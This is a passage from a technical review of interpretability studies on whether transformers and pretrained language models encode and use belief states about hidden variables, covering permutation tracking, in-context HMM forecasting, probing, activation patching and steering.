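Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity method, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the plain tree. Models starting from random weights always learned the plain tree if they were first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents in which each topic favored certain permutations. Training on completely random documents had no such effect, so the documents' statistical structure must have mattered.

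Some models never get past the parity stage. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers from random weights on similar tasks. On long sequences of three-object rearrangements, the transformers got the parity right but got the exact order right only about a third of the time.

The same happened with other partial information. For the 12 even permutations of four objects, a transformer almost always identified the correct set of four permutations (99.96%) but chose the correct one within it only 25% of the time. Probes could decode the set but did little better than chance on the permutation within it. A high score for one part of a latent state therefore doesn't imply that the network tracks the rest.

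### A recurrent network that updates its estimate

Zhang and Li also trained LSTMs and GRUs, which passed the kind of test that Riechers and colleagues had not run. The task used the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Partway through training, the networks tracked the positions of two objects but not the other three, which left three possible orders.

Three directions in the activations encoded these two positions in four of the networks, and seven did in the other two. Zhang and Li replaced the components along these directions with those from another sequence, then let the network continue with its original inputs. Over the next 50 actions, 90.0% to 99.9% of its predictions matched where those actions would move the two objects from the substituted positions. When Zhang and Li replaced all the other components instead, the predictions mostly followed the original positions.

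This is good evidence for the recursive reading of the two-stage hypothesis in these networks. Later predictions depended on an earlier encoded estimate, and each new action changed that estimate correctly. However, the training target was the latent state itself, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### From permutations to ordinary language

Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same algorithms for situations described in ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied pretrained models without fine-tuning them. The text described the contents of seven boxes and then gave instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". The model had to name the contents of one box.

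In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word before the answer could identify which objects were in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. But probes for which box held each object mentioned in the text stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance was about 12%. The model therefore did not seem to keep an up-to-date record of all the boxes while reading.

Tang and colleagues also looked for earlier contents of the box in earlier layers, where step-by-step updating would put them, and did not find them. This result alone would also fit a tree, whose intermediate results are combined actions instead of earlier states. Their interventions on attention heads give more specific evidence. When an instruction had put an object into a box, heads at the last word attended to that object in the text and made the model more likely to name it.

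They suggest that the results differ from Li and colleagues' because the text names the objects, so a model can look them up directly. A permutation of positions does not name the object that ends up in each place, so the model has to combine the actions to find out.

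## Pretrained language models predicting hidden Markov sequences

Tang and colleagues tested pretrained language models on sentences about boxes, where the instructions fully determine the answer. To test how such models handle noisy evidence, researchers can instead prompt them with a long string of symbols from an HMM and examine their predictions of the next symbol. The model hasn't been trained on this process and its weights stay fixed, so it has to infer the transition and emission probabilities from the prompt while also estimating the current latent state. This is called in-context learning, which means learning from the prompt alone.

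In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that several open models predict hidden Markov sequences well. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), they tried to identify the algorithm behind these predictions.

### Forecasts that approach the optimum

In the main experiments of the second study, every process had four latent states. The researchers combined three alphabet sizes (two, four or eight symbols) with five levels of randomness for the transitions and five for the emissions, for 75 settings in total. For each setting, they generated 4,096 sequences and tested forecasts after 4 to 4,096 symbols. They used 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They kept only the probabilities that a model gave to valid symbols and rescaled them to sum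 to one.

In most settings, the forecasts approached those of an exact filter given the true probabilities. The Qwen models did so most consistently. The Llama and Gemma models fell further short of the filter when the process was very random, and the OLMo models got worse once the prompt reached about a thousand symbols. Most models failed in the easiest setting, where the sequence repeats one symbol. Dai and colleagues think this failure comes from pretraining on natural text, and they left this setting out of the later analysis.

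The 2025 study covered 234 settings, with up to 64 latent states and 64 symbols. Its benchmark was the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of latent states and so discards some of the uncertainty that a filter keeps. The models matched this benchmark reliably when the sequences were fairly predictable and the process quickly lost information about its past states. Processes that lost this information more slowly required longer prompts. For a given amount of randomness, the number of latent states made no difference.

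Language models can also predict some real data. Given more than a thousand trials from one mouse in a visual decision task, a language model predicted the mouse's next choice with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for an HMM-based model designed by neuroscientists. But for rats learning from rewards that drifted over time, longer prompts barely improved its predictions, and a specialized model did much better.

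### The candidate algorithms

An accurate forecast doesn't reveal how a model computed it, so Dai and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with those of several algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it forecasts | Keeps a running state estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | Uses the true probabilities to predict and update the belief | Yes |
| Spectral | Counts symbols, pairs and triples in the prompt, derives a matrix for each symbol, and updates a state vector with these matrices | Yes |
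| Linear window | Fits a separate weight to each symbol at each of the last n positions | No |
| Non-linear window | Learns a separate forecast for every possible string of n symbols | No |
| Baum–Welch | Guesses the transition and emission probabilities, filters with them, improves the guess and repeats | Yes |

The exact filter is only a benchmark, because a language model does not start with the true probabilities. Of the two window methods, the non-linear one needs more data. With four symbols and a window of six, the linear method has 24 inputs, while the non-linear one must learn forecasts for 4,096 strings. Even the longest prompts contain each of these strings only about once on average. The linear method can therefore use longer windows, but it misses any effect that depends on a combination of symbols.

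No algorithm matched the models in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out only Baum–Welch, a form of expectation-maximization, because it forecast well after very few symbols, whereas the models needed long prompts. However, they had given the number of latent states to Baum–Welch but not to the models. Baum–Welch's performance also depends heavily on how it is run. It converged slowly and often unreliably in the 2025 study, but performed strongly in 2026 with ten random restarts.

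The comparison therefore excludes this well-informed version of Baum–Welch, but not every method that estimates the process's probabilities and then filters. The spectral method is the only remaining candidate that learns from the prompt and keeps a running estimate, and it represents filtering poorly because it needs a long prompt before its counts of pairs and triples become reliable.

Dai and colleagues also proved that transformers can implement all three remaining methods using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the lengths involved. For the spectral method, a transformer can combine the matrices in a tree, much like the rearrangements in the permutation task.

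The proof for windows starts from an exact formula in which the best forecast is a matrix multiplied by an indicator of the last n symbols. The matrix depends on the belief from just before the window, so it changes at every step. A window method learns a fixed matrix, which approximates the best forecast only when that older belief no longer matters much.

### Probing for an algorithm's own quantities

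Dai and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27) and activations of 2,048 numbers. At each layer, they found the k directions in which the activations varied most, and fitted a penalized linear regression from these directions to a quantity that one of the algorithms computes. They fitted the regression on 80% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. The quantity was the belief state for the filter, the state vector for the spectral method, and the forecast itself for the window methods, which have no state estimate.

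They then took 1,024 pairs of sequences for which the algorithm's most likely state or symbol differed. They ran the model on the first sequence and changed the activation at the last position of one layer in one of three ways:

1. The full patch replaces all 2,048 numbers with those from the second sequence.
2. The subspace patch replaces only the components along the k main directions.
3. The probe patch makes the smallest change that gives the probe the reading it should have for the second sequence.

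For a belief over four states, the probe patch moves the activation in at most three directions, because the four probabilities sum to one. A patch counts as successful if the model's most likely next symbol becomes the one the algorithm would predict for the second sequence.

Dai and colleagues restricted the probe to the main directions to find features the model uses. But a model can also use directions along which its activations vary little. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) shrank part of the belief encoded in a small trained network to a tenth of its size and enlarged the weights that read it to compensate. That part's share of the activation variance changed by a factor of 20 to 100, while the effect of interventions and the R² of an unpenalized probe stayed the same. In a constructed example with stronger shrinking, an unpenalized probe's R² stayed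 at 0.954, but a penalized probe's fell to 0.139.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B also depended on k. On a process with three latent states, the R² with nine directions was high only in the early and late layers. With 243 directions, the probe decoded the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward, and its output showed a noisy version of the fractal that Shai and colleagues found. The middle layers therefore also contained the belief, but spread over directions with less variance.

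A general-purpose language model is unlikely to have finished filtering an unfamiliar process after two of its 28 layers. The probe is probably computing much of the belief itself, as it did with Abdullah X's untrained transformers. Dai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the training examples as a control, but do not report running the probe on Qwen3-1.7B with random weights.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another possible check, a control task in which every word has a fixed random label. A probe that does well on these labels must be memorizing words. The equivalent here would assign a fixed random "belief" to each short string of symbols.

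### Decodable information without causal effect

Dai and colleagues focused on two regimes, each with four states and four symbols. In what they call the belief-dominated regime, the state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy. If all the states behave alike, their settings imply that the state stays the same 93% of the time and the symbol matches it 65% of the time. In the observation-dominated regime, these two percentages are swapped.

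Suppose each state is named after its typical symbol, and an observer who starts with no information sees A, A, A, B. In the slow, noisy regime, the B is probably an error. The exact filter gives the next symbol a 50% chance of being A and a 21% chance of being B. A two-symbol rule, which looks only at what usually follows a B, would favor B at 44%. In the other regime, the B probably means the state has changed. Both methods favor B, and forecasting from the last symbol alone is nearly optimal.

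The main results, with k = 8, were:

| Quantity | Where | Decodable | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's belief | Qwen3-1.7B, slow and noisy regime, layers 0–2 | Yes | Fails, even with the full patch |
| Filter's belief | Qwen3-1.7B, both regimes, later layers | Yes | All three patches can change the forecast as expected |
| Two-symbol forecast | Qwen3-1.7B, slow and noisy regime | Yes | Almost none |
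| Two-symbol forecast | Qwen3-1.7B, fast and clear regime | Yes | Nearly as strong as for the filter's belief |
| Filter's belief | OLMo-2-1B, both regimes | Yes | Fails, even with the full patch |

After a long prompt, the two-symbol forecast depends almost entirely on the last symbol. A probe can recover that symbol even from an untrained network, so the forecast is always decodable. The interventions show that the model does not simply follow this forecast when older symbols matter.

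The probe patch on the filter's belief redirected the forecast by changing at most three directions, which supports the causal reading of the two-stage hypothesis. A probe's directions do not always have this effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* found that many of the features that contributed to the probe's reading in the language model it examined had no effect on the model's answer, though some did.

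But the patches may have changed a finished forecast rather than the belief about the hidden state that the model uses to compute it. In the slow, noisy regime, only patches in the late layers affected the output, according to an appendix. The output head, when applied directly to those layers, already favors the valid symbols. With four states and four symbols, the forecast usually determines the belief, so a patch that changes one also changes the other.

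The failure in OLMo-2-1B is also less informative than it seems. Replacing the whole activation after the last layer gives the model's own forecast for the second sequence. If even this patch fails, either the model forecasts the second sequence badly or something went wrong in the patching. The first explanation is plausible because the OLMo models were the weakest forecasters in the study. The result still shows that a belief can be decoded from a model that does not use it to forecast well, but the poor forecasts would have shown this without any intervention.

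Li and colleagues more cleanly separated the information a network encodes from the information it uses. They trained small transformers on processes whose latent state had two parts, then fine-tuned them to answer questions that depended only on the first part. After fine-tuning, the information about the second part that was relevant to the next symbol remained 98% as decodable as before, but its effect on the answers fell to 15% of the original level. The same networks still used that information to predict the next symbol.

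### Why an early patch can fail

The patch may have failed in layers 0 to 2 even if the model uses the early belief, because Dai and colleagues changed the activation only at the last position. The earlier positions still contained the first sequence's symbols. Suppose the first sequence ends in A, A, A, B and the second in C, C, C, B. An early patch makes the last position encode a belief that favors state c, but later layers can still use attention to gather the three As, rebuild the original belief and forecast an A. Li and colleagues also note that a transformer can recompute its belief from the context when it has to make a decision.

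The same explanation accounts for the difference between the regimes. When the last symbol almost determines the prediction, the patch replaces the one position that matters, so later layers can rebuild little from the other positions.

Alternatively, later layers may never use the early belief. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing. Patching only the last position can't distinguish these explanations, so Dai and colleagues also replaced the activations at several neighboring positions.

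Replacing the last position together with up to five positions before it had an effect that grew with the number of positions replaced. Replacing only the second-to-last position hardly changed the forecast. When the symbols were noisy, replacing the preceding four to six positions was often enough to produce the second sequence's forecast. The model therefore gathers information from several recent positions. The effect was strongest at later layers, so the model continues to gather this information well into the network.

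Outside HMMs, too, the layers where information is decodable can differ from those where interventions work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. A probe could distinguish two tasks equally well at every layer, but intervening along a direction that separates images from text had by far its clearest effect at layer 5. Even a probe restricted to that direction did well across layers 0 to 15, so it could not have identified layer 5.

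### A small transformer that reads a window

Dai and colleagues also trained small transformers from random weights on a single HMM, so that the networks could store its probabilities in their weights. They followed the setup of Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), who had found in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* that the length of sequence a transformer can learn to handle is related to its depth. One layer with a single attention head was enough for the process Dai and colleagues chose, which had three latent states and three symbols. On a similar process with twelve symbols, up to 24 layers did not improve the forecasts.

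Attention focused mostly on the last six symbols. In a one-layer transformer, a symbol that gets almost no attention has almost no effect on the forecast, so this is good evidence that the network is a finite-window predictor. The attention window was wider when the symbols were noisier, as expected, and also when the transitions were more random. By the paper's own definitions, more random transitions make the process forget its past state faster, so the extra width in that case does not reflect a need for older symbols. The appendix instead attributes it to slower mixing, meaning that the process takes longer to forget.

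To examine the second stage, the researchers fitted a probe that reconstructs the recent symbols from the activation after attention. They multiplied this probe by the best weights for forecasting from those symbols, and the product almost equaled the network's own output weights. They conclude that attention collects a window of symbols and that the output map applies a nearly optimal linear predictor to it. On this account, the network works in two stages, but the first produces a record of recent symbols instead of a belief about the hidden state.

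However, the match between the weights is weak evidence for such a record. Regression is linear in its target, so the product is the same map that regressing the window predictor's forecast directly on the activation would give. That map will resemble the network's output weights whenever the network's forecasts agree with the window predictor's, whatever else the activation contains.

A single head is also poorly suited to keeping six symbols separate, because it adds their vectors together. If the attention weights depend only on position, an A two steps ago and an A five steps ago add vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. The result would resemble the discounted count of symbols that Piotrowski and colleagues found in their one-layer transformers and interpreted as an approximate belief.

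The two accounts are also consistent about what happens after attention. Dai and colleagues compared the network with both window methods using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The final forecasts matched the non-linear method almost perfectly, while their similarity to the linear method fell to 0.97 for longer windows. Before the MLP, the activation matched the linear method better, at 0.95 compared with 0.76 for the non-linear method. Attention therefore seems to add up separate contributions from recent symbols, and the MLP accounts for how they interact.

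### Do the language models run a filter?

Dai and colleagues conclude that the language models "do not implement statistically optimal, iterative inference". They think the models instead learn an approximation based on a window of recent symbols, even when a longer memory would improve the forecasts. This seems to conflict with their finding that the forecasts approach those of the exact filter.

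A theorem shows that there need not be a conflict. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, compared the best forecaster that uses only the last k symbols with one that uses the entire past. Write δₖ for the average extra loss of the first. Now suppose an observer starts reading a sequence in the middle. Not knowing the earlier symbols costs the observer δ₀ on the first symbol, δ₁ on the second, and so on. In total, this cost cannot exceed the information that the past contains about the future, which for an HMM with n latent states is at most log n. Longer windows never do worse, so:

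δₖ ≤ (log n) / k

For four latent states, log n is 1.39 nats, so a window of 139 symbols is always within 0.01 nats of the optimum on average, even if the influence of the past never fades. Noisy processes usually need a much shorter window because their symbols carry less information about the state.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster has learned the right forecast for every string in its window, which can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the window's length. Sharan and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can avoid this growth for some HMMs. But near-optimal forecasts alone don't show that a model filters.

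The results don't show that the model uses a short window either. Compared with the filter, a predictor limited to a few symbols should do worst when the state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, and longer prompts could not close that gap. For Qwen3-8B, one of the best forecasters in the study, Dai and colleagues found no clear relationship between the remaining gap and the randomness of the transitions or emissions. If this model uses a window, the window must be long enough to work well across these settings.

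Two comparisons support the view that Qwen3-1.7B uses a linear window. In the slow, noisy regime, the model's forecasts came close to the linear window's after 64 symbols, while those of the two-symbol and spectral methods still lagged after 4,096. Patching the linear window's forecast also had a stronger effect than patching the quantities from the other two methods. Dai and colleagues argue that the agreement between these results links the model's internal computation to its performance.

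Part of that agreement is automatic, because the score of a full patch after the last layer only measures how often the model's forecast agrees with the algorithm's. An algorithm that forecasts like the model will therefore score well, even if it reaches its forecasts in a different way.

Patching the filter's belief worked too, and Dai and colleagues do not report that patching the window forecast worked better. The comparison also lacks a strong alternative, because the exact filter has the true probabilities from the start. A model that learns from the prompt will differ from it at first, even if the model filters perfectly with its current estimates. A fairer comparison would start with a broad range of possible HMMs, update the probability of each as symbols arrive, and filter with each.

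The researchers also looked for signs that the model learns the linear window's weights from the prompt. The probe's error for these weights was low in the early layers, higher in the middle and low again toward the end. They report only the squared error, which can be small just because the weights hardly differ between prompts, and not R², which would correct for this. For the matrices of the spectral method, the error fell from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ as the symbols became noisier, because the matrices became nearly constant.

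A simple test could distinguish a filter from a short-window predictor without access to activations. A researcher could change one symbol ten steps back in a long prompt, which would hardly affect any estimate of the process's probabilities. A predictor with a six-symbol window would give almost the same forecast as before, while a filter's forecast should change by an amount that Bayes' rule determines.

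Other evidence suggests that language models retain more than a next-symbol forecast. Li and colleagues report that Balcells and others (2026) found belief states in open language models and showed by intervention that the models use them. These states included information that does not help predict the next symbol but helps predict later ones, like the extra information in RRXOR. Li and colleagues repeated the probing on three pairs of Qwen models, each with a version before and after further training, and could decode such information from both versions. A record of recent symbols could also contain this information, so the finding is not evidence that the models do more than keep such a record.

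Qwen3-1.7B does not seem to use step-by-step filtering, in which the model computes each belief from the previous one. The clearest evidence is that replacing the entire activation at the second-to-last position had little effect on the forecast. If the model filtered step by step, this replacement should have changed the forecast substantially at some layer, at least when the symbols were noisy. The model could still combine estimates from several earlier positions or merge the evidence in a tree.

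Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a GRU trained on a small HMM and got the opposite result. When they swapped part of the encoded belief between two sequences midway, the network's later forecasts changed as much as an exact filter's did under the same swap. They then fine-tuned the network on answers that did not require this information. Afterward, the part of the belief that was irrelevant to the next symbol had only 1% of its former effect on later forecasts, although about half of it could still be decoded.

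## A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

The researchers in the previous section designed the processes behind their prompts, so they could calculate the correct belief state. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, because its latent states are unknown. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states without a list of latent states and found 13 groups of directions in which the activations roughly filled a triangle or a pyramid, as beliefs about three or four states would. Levinson then pushed the activations toward one corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's meaning. Eight groups had clear enough meanings for this test, and they scored between 0.118 and 0.419. Groups assembled at random scored between 0.150 and 0.358, so the test barely separated the two kinds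 of group.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known latent state to text while a language model was writing it. The aim was to see whether a small transformer trained only on the finished text would track that state, as the transformers of Shai and colleagues had done with artificial symbols.

### Steering a writer around a ring

The writer, or teacher, is Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained language model. Jerpelea used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Jerpelea chose eight of the about 16,000 directions at the teacher's layer 12. These eight were nearly perpendicular to one another, did not occur together in ordinary text and affected the teacher's choice of words. Their meanings did not matter, but Jerpelea preferred ones that a reader would not notice.

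For every token (a word or part of a word), Jerpelea added one of the eight directions to the teacher's residual stream. Later layers undid a change made at only one layer, so Jerpelea added the direction at every layer from 12 to 23. The latent state is the number of the active direction, and the eight states form a ring. At each token, the state stays the same with probability 0.95 and moves to each of its two neighbors with probability 0.025, so each state lasts 20 tokens on average.

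The teacher generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, about 102 million tokens in total. The text looks like English but is often odd. In one sample, a game "will be presented in light of the same engines of the original game".

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) gave reason to expect that the steering would leave a trace another model could learn. Morgulis and Hewitt fine-tuned a student model on innocuous-looking data from a steered teacher, and the student acquired the teacher's bias and even the steering vector itself. Jerpelea's student, a 12-layer transformer with 110 million parameters, started from random weights instead and learned only to predict the next token. It had to separate the planted state from everything else that varies in the text, much as the transformers of Shai and colleagues separated several artificial processes running in parallel.

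### Calculating the exact belief

A filter needs to know how likely each token was under each of the eight directions. The teacher can supply these probabilities. Write Pⱼ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) for the probability that it gives to token xₜ after the earlier text while direction j is active. The belief is then:

bₜ(j) ∝ Pⱼ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · Σᵢ T(i, j) · bₜ₋₁(i)

These are the usual predict and update steps, except that the emission probabilities change with the text. They give the exact belief only if each token depends solely on the visible text and the current state. Language models normally store and reuse their intermediate results for earlier tokens. If the teacher had reused results from steered runs, each token would have depended on the whole sequence of past states, and an observer would have had to track every possible sequence. Jerpelea avoided this by recomputing the results for the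 earlier text, without steering, at every token.

Suppose the observer is certain that the current state is 3. For the next token, the ring gives state 3 a probability of 0.95, states 2 and 4 a probability of 0.025 each, and the others zero. If that token is twice as likely under direction 4 as under any other, the belief in state 4 rises to 0.049, whereas the same evidence for direction 7 would leave the belief in state 7 at zero.

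Jerpelea estimates that each token provides only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state. A typical stretch of 20 tokens therefore provides 1 to 2 nats, while singling out one of eight equally likely states takes 2.08 nats. Even the exact filter's most likely state is correct only 76.2% of the time.

### What the probe found

Jerpelea fitted a linear probe to the exact belief on 4,000 new documents and tested it on 1,000 more. At the best layer, R² was 0.49. The state the probe rated most likely was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This improvement over guessing was 71% of the exact filter's improvement.

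One control model learned from text the teacher wrote without steering. Its R² was low, although the probe still identified the state more often than chance. This model's activations also contain information about recent words, so the result suggests that the probe could not have reached 0.49 from general knowledge of English alone. Jerpelea reports no control with random weights.

A second control model learned from text with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying, but in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the ring documents, its R² was 0.41 and its accuracy was 52%. A model can therefore reach most of the main student's score by learning which words are typical of each direction, without learning the ring.

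As with Mess3, the hidden variable may be decodable partly because the model predicts well. The teacher receives the same added vector in every context, so each direction probably favors roughly the same words whatever the text is about.

### The difference of 0.08

Jerpelea attributes the main student's remaining advantage of 0.08 to knowledge of the ring. When the state changes, a reader who knows the ring has two candidates for the new state, while one who doesn't has seven.

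The two models score the same on the first stretch of each document, before any change of state, which supports this explanation. At that point no earlier state can narrow down the current one, and first stretches follow the same rules in both training sets. The main student is therefore no better at recognizing the eight directions, and its advantage must arise after a change.

The student could produce this difference without updating a previous belief. It could keep a discounted sum of evidence, like the one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, and count words typical of state 2 slightly toward state 3. This would also help after a change and make almost no difference before one.

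The size of the difference is uncertain too. Jerpelea reports no repeated training runs, so some of it could be chance. But the probe may also have hidden part of the real difference. Jerpelea fitted it to the ring filter's beliefs for both models, so it could learn to turn traces of an earlier state 2 into some belief in state 3. Part of the control's 0.41 may therefore come from what the probe learned about the ring rather than from the model.

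### A ring that draws itself

Jerpelea also examined whether the student arranges the eight states in a ring. Averaging the activations over all tokens written in a given state gave one point per state. In layers 9 to 11, the eight points fell in the exact order of the ring when projected onto the two main directions of variation.

Jerpelea warns that this result is easy to misread. Just after a change from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. The previous state is always a neighbor, so these traces would pull each state's average activations toward those of its neighbors.

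A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the eight states have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and that the two neighboring states together contribute a quarter of each average. The averages of neighbors then have a cosine similarity of 0.32, those of states two steps apart 0.03, and those of more distant states zero. Plotted along their two main directions, the averages would form a perfect ring, even though the network had only a short memory of the text.

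To remove these traces, Jerpelea recalculated the averages from first stretches only. The ring disappeared from the two main directions, but it could still exist in others. Jerpelea therefore looked for any two vectors u and v that place the average μᵢ of each state i on a circle (or ellipse):

μᵢ ≈ u · cos(2πi/8) + v · sin(2πi/8)

At layer 11, the best fit explained 38% of the variance among the averages. Jerpelea then repeated the fit for all 2,520 possible orders of eight states on a ring, and the true order fitted best. In both control models, the true order ranked near the middle. The probability of it ranking first by luck is 1 in 2,520, and would still be less than 1 in 200 if all 12 layers were searched.

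The ring is real but weak. The true order explains only nine percentage points more of the variation than the average across all orders. That average is always 2/7, or 29%, because eight points can differ in seven dimensions and each fit uses two of them.

The ring may also result from the encoded belief rather than being a separate fact about how the network arranges the states. The exact filter has no way to determine that a document is still in its first stretch, so it always assigns some probability to an undetected move to a neighbor. Its belief in states 2 and 4, averaged over tokens written in state 3, is therefore higher than its belief in states 6 and 7. This difference has little effect on R², but it would produce a ring in the averages of any activations that encode the belief linearly. In that case, the ordering test is further evidence that the student learned the transitions.

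### The missing intervention

Jerpelea steered the teacher but did not intervene on the student, and acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The results therefore support only the decodability reading of the two-stage hypothesis.

This construction would allow a precise test because the correct forecast for any belief is known. It is the average of the teacher's eight forecasts, weighted by the predicted probability of each state. A researcher could change the student's encoded belief from state 3 to state 7 and check whether the student's forecast moves the right amount from the teacher's forecast under direction 3 toward the one under direction 7.

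Such an edit may have to cover many positions and layers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) describes a test on a fine-tuned model that makes recommendations after receiving feedback. Changing the encoded belief at one position and layer had no effect. The researchers then blended in a different belief at the feedback token and the next 32 tokens, across eight consecutive layers. When those layers were 18 to 25, the recommendations followed the new belief with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. In some upper layers, a probe could still decode the belief, but changing it there no longer worked.

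### A pretrained model reading numbers

Researchers can also use random numbers to give a language model a known latent variable. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, prompted Llama 3.2 1B with integers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. Each of these integers is a single token for this model, so its output directly gives a probability for every possible next number. After about 100 numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the predicted distribution closely matched those of the source.

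The researchers fitted linear probes to tell apart nine sources with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Accuracy was 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. They probed the activations at the commas, so attention must have carried the information there from the numbers. But even random attention could carry much of that information, as in Abdullah X's untrained transformers.

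Next, they changed the mean of the source from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's output moved quickly to 700, but the standard deviation first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to its correct value.

Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that the source never changes. After 300 new numbers, that observer would still expect a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196, so the model clearly does something else. But a filter that allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly, and so would a fading average of recent numbers. With 95% of its weight on the new numbers, such an average would give a nearly correct mean of 680 but a standard deviation of 133, which is still too large, and this resembles the observed lag. However, a fixed average would not explain why the model adapted faster to later switches when the source switched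 back and forth several times.

The model may also forecast without estimating a mean and standard deviation as separate quantities. In *Density estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave similar prompts to LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral and compared the forecasts with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability at each observed number and adds the bumps up. A version with two adjustable parameters, the width and shape of the bumps, closely matched the models' forecasts as the prompts grew longer. A probe could still decode the mean from a network that worked this way, because the positions of the bumps determine the mean.

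### Steering the estimate of the mean

Sarfati and colleagues did test interventions. They took last-layer activations from prompts with a mean of 300 and moved them halfway along a straight line toward the average activation for a mean of 700. The output's mean rose to about 500, but its standard deviation also grew well beyond 100. When they moved the activations along a curve through the average activations for the means in between, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. They conclude that the model encodes its beliefs along curved surfaces, and that straight-line steering moves activations off those surfaces.

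An intervention after the last layer may change only the finished forecast. This is the main limitation of the evidence for the two-stage hypothesis, as it was with the swaps in Abdullah X's study.

The widening may also reflect the output more than the belief. Without the normalization between the last layer and the output head, moving halfway along a straight line would average the logarithms of two forecasts. For two exact normal curves with means of 300 and 700, this gives a normal curve with a mean of 500 and an unchanged standard deviation. The widening must therefore come from the normalization or from forecasts that are not exactly normal, perhaps in their tails.

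An independent reproduction, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, confirmed the steering results but could not reproduce the reported similarity between interpolated and fitted probe directions, even with the original code. The probes used fewer dimensions at the last layer, but the reproduction found that this drop disappeared with a different fitting method, so it was at least partly a property of the probes.

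The same group later intervened before the last layer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28 of 32, they replaced the activation with points along a path between two days. Along a curved path, the probability moved through the days in order, while along a straight line it jumped between days that are not adjacent. These activations do affect the answer, but the question determines the day, so the model doesn't have to infer it from noisy evidence.

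In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model to rate how happy, sad or frightening a short story was after each sentence. Probes at layer 9 could predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without the question. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction at seven layers at once changed the ratings, but pushing them at a single layer did not, because later layers corrected the change. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger. This is causal evidence from a setting much closer to ordinary reading, but the experiment defines the model's belief by its own ratings. There is no exact belief to compare them with, so the experiment cannot show whether the model updates by the right amount after each sentence.

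## Language models built with separate state and prediction parts

Some recent language models are built with one part that processes the text so far and another that uses the result to predict the next token. This division is similar to the two stages that researchers looked for in the networks in the previous sections, whose design did not impose one.

The first part of these models is called the "state", which here means stored context that later positions may need to look up. It is different from the latent state of an HMM.

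### One activation, two jobs

In an ordinary transformer, the activation at each position helps to predict the next token, and later positions can also read it through attention. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, show how both jobs enter into training. Write ℓⱼ for the prediction loss at position j, and ∇ᵢℓⱼ for the part of its gradient that passes through the computation at position i. Up to a constant factor, the training signal at position i is:

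∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σⱼ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, with j running over all positions after i

The first term improves the prediction at position i, and the sum improves what position i stores for later predictions. Monea and colleagues hypothesize that the two compete. The formula doesn't prove this, because training always adds up many signals, and information that helps the current prediction may also help later ones.

To test the hypothesis, they inserted an extra "predict" slot after every token. In "the cat sat", for example, the slot after "cat" has to predict "sat". Later positions can attend to all earlier tokens, but only to the predict slots of the last 64 positions, so the tokens supply the long-term context. The model uses the same weights for tokens and predict slots.

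This model processes twice as many positions, so it might do better just because it computes more. As a control, Monea and colleagues trained a version in which the predict slots did both jobs, making the predictions and supplying the long-term context. The table shows how much each version lowered the loss of an ordinary transformer trained on the same 20 billion tokens, in nats per token:

| Parameters | Extra slots, both jobs together | Extra slots, jobs separated |
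|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| 131 million | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| 379 million | 0.037 | 0.058 |
| 831 million | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| 1.68 billion | 0.048 | 0.068 |

Separating the state and prediction parts accounts for about 0.02 nats of the improvement at every model size. The rest comes from the extra computation. This part grows with model size and makes up about 70% of the improvement in the largest model.

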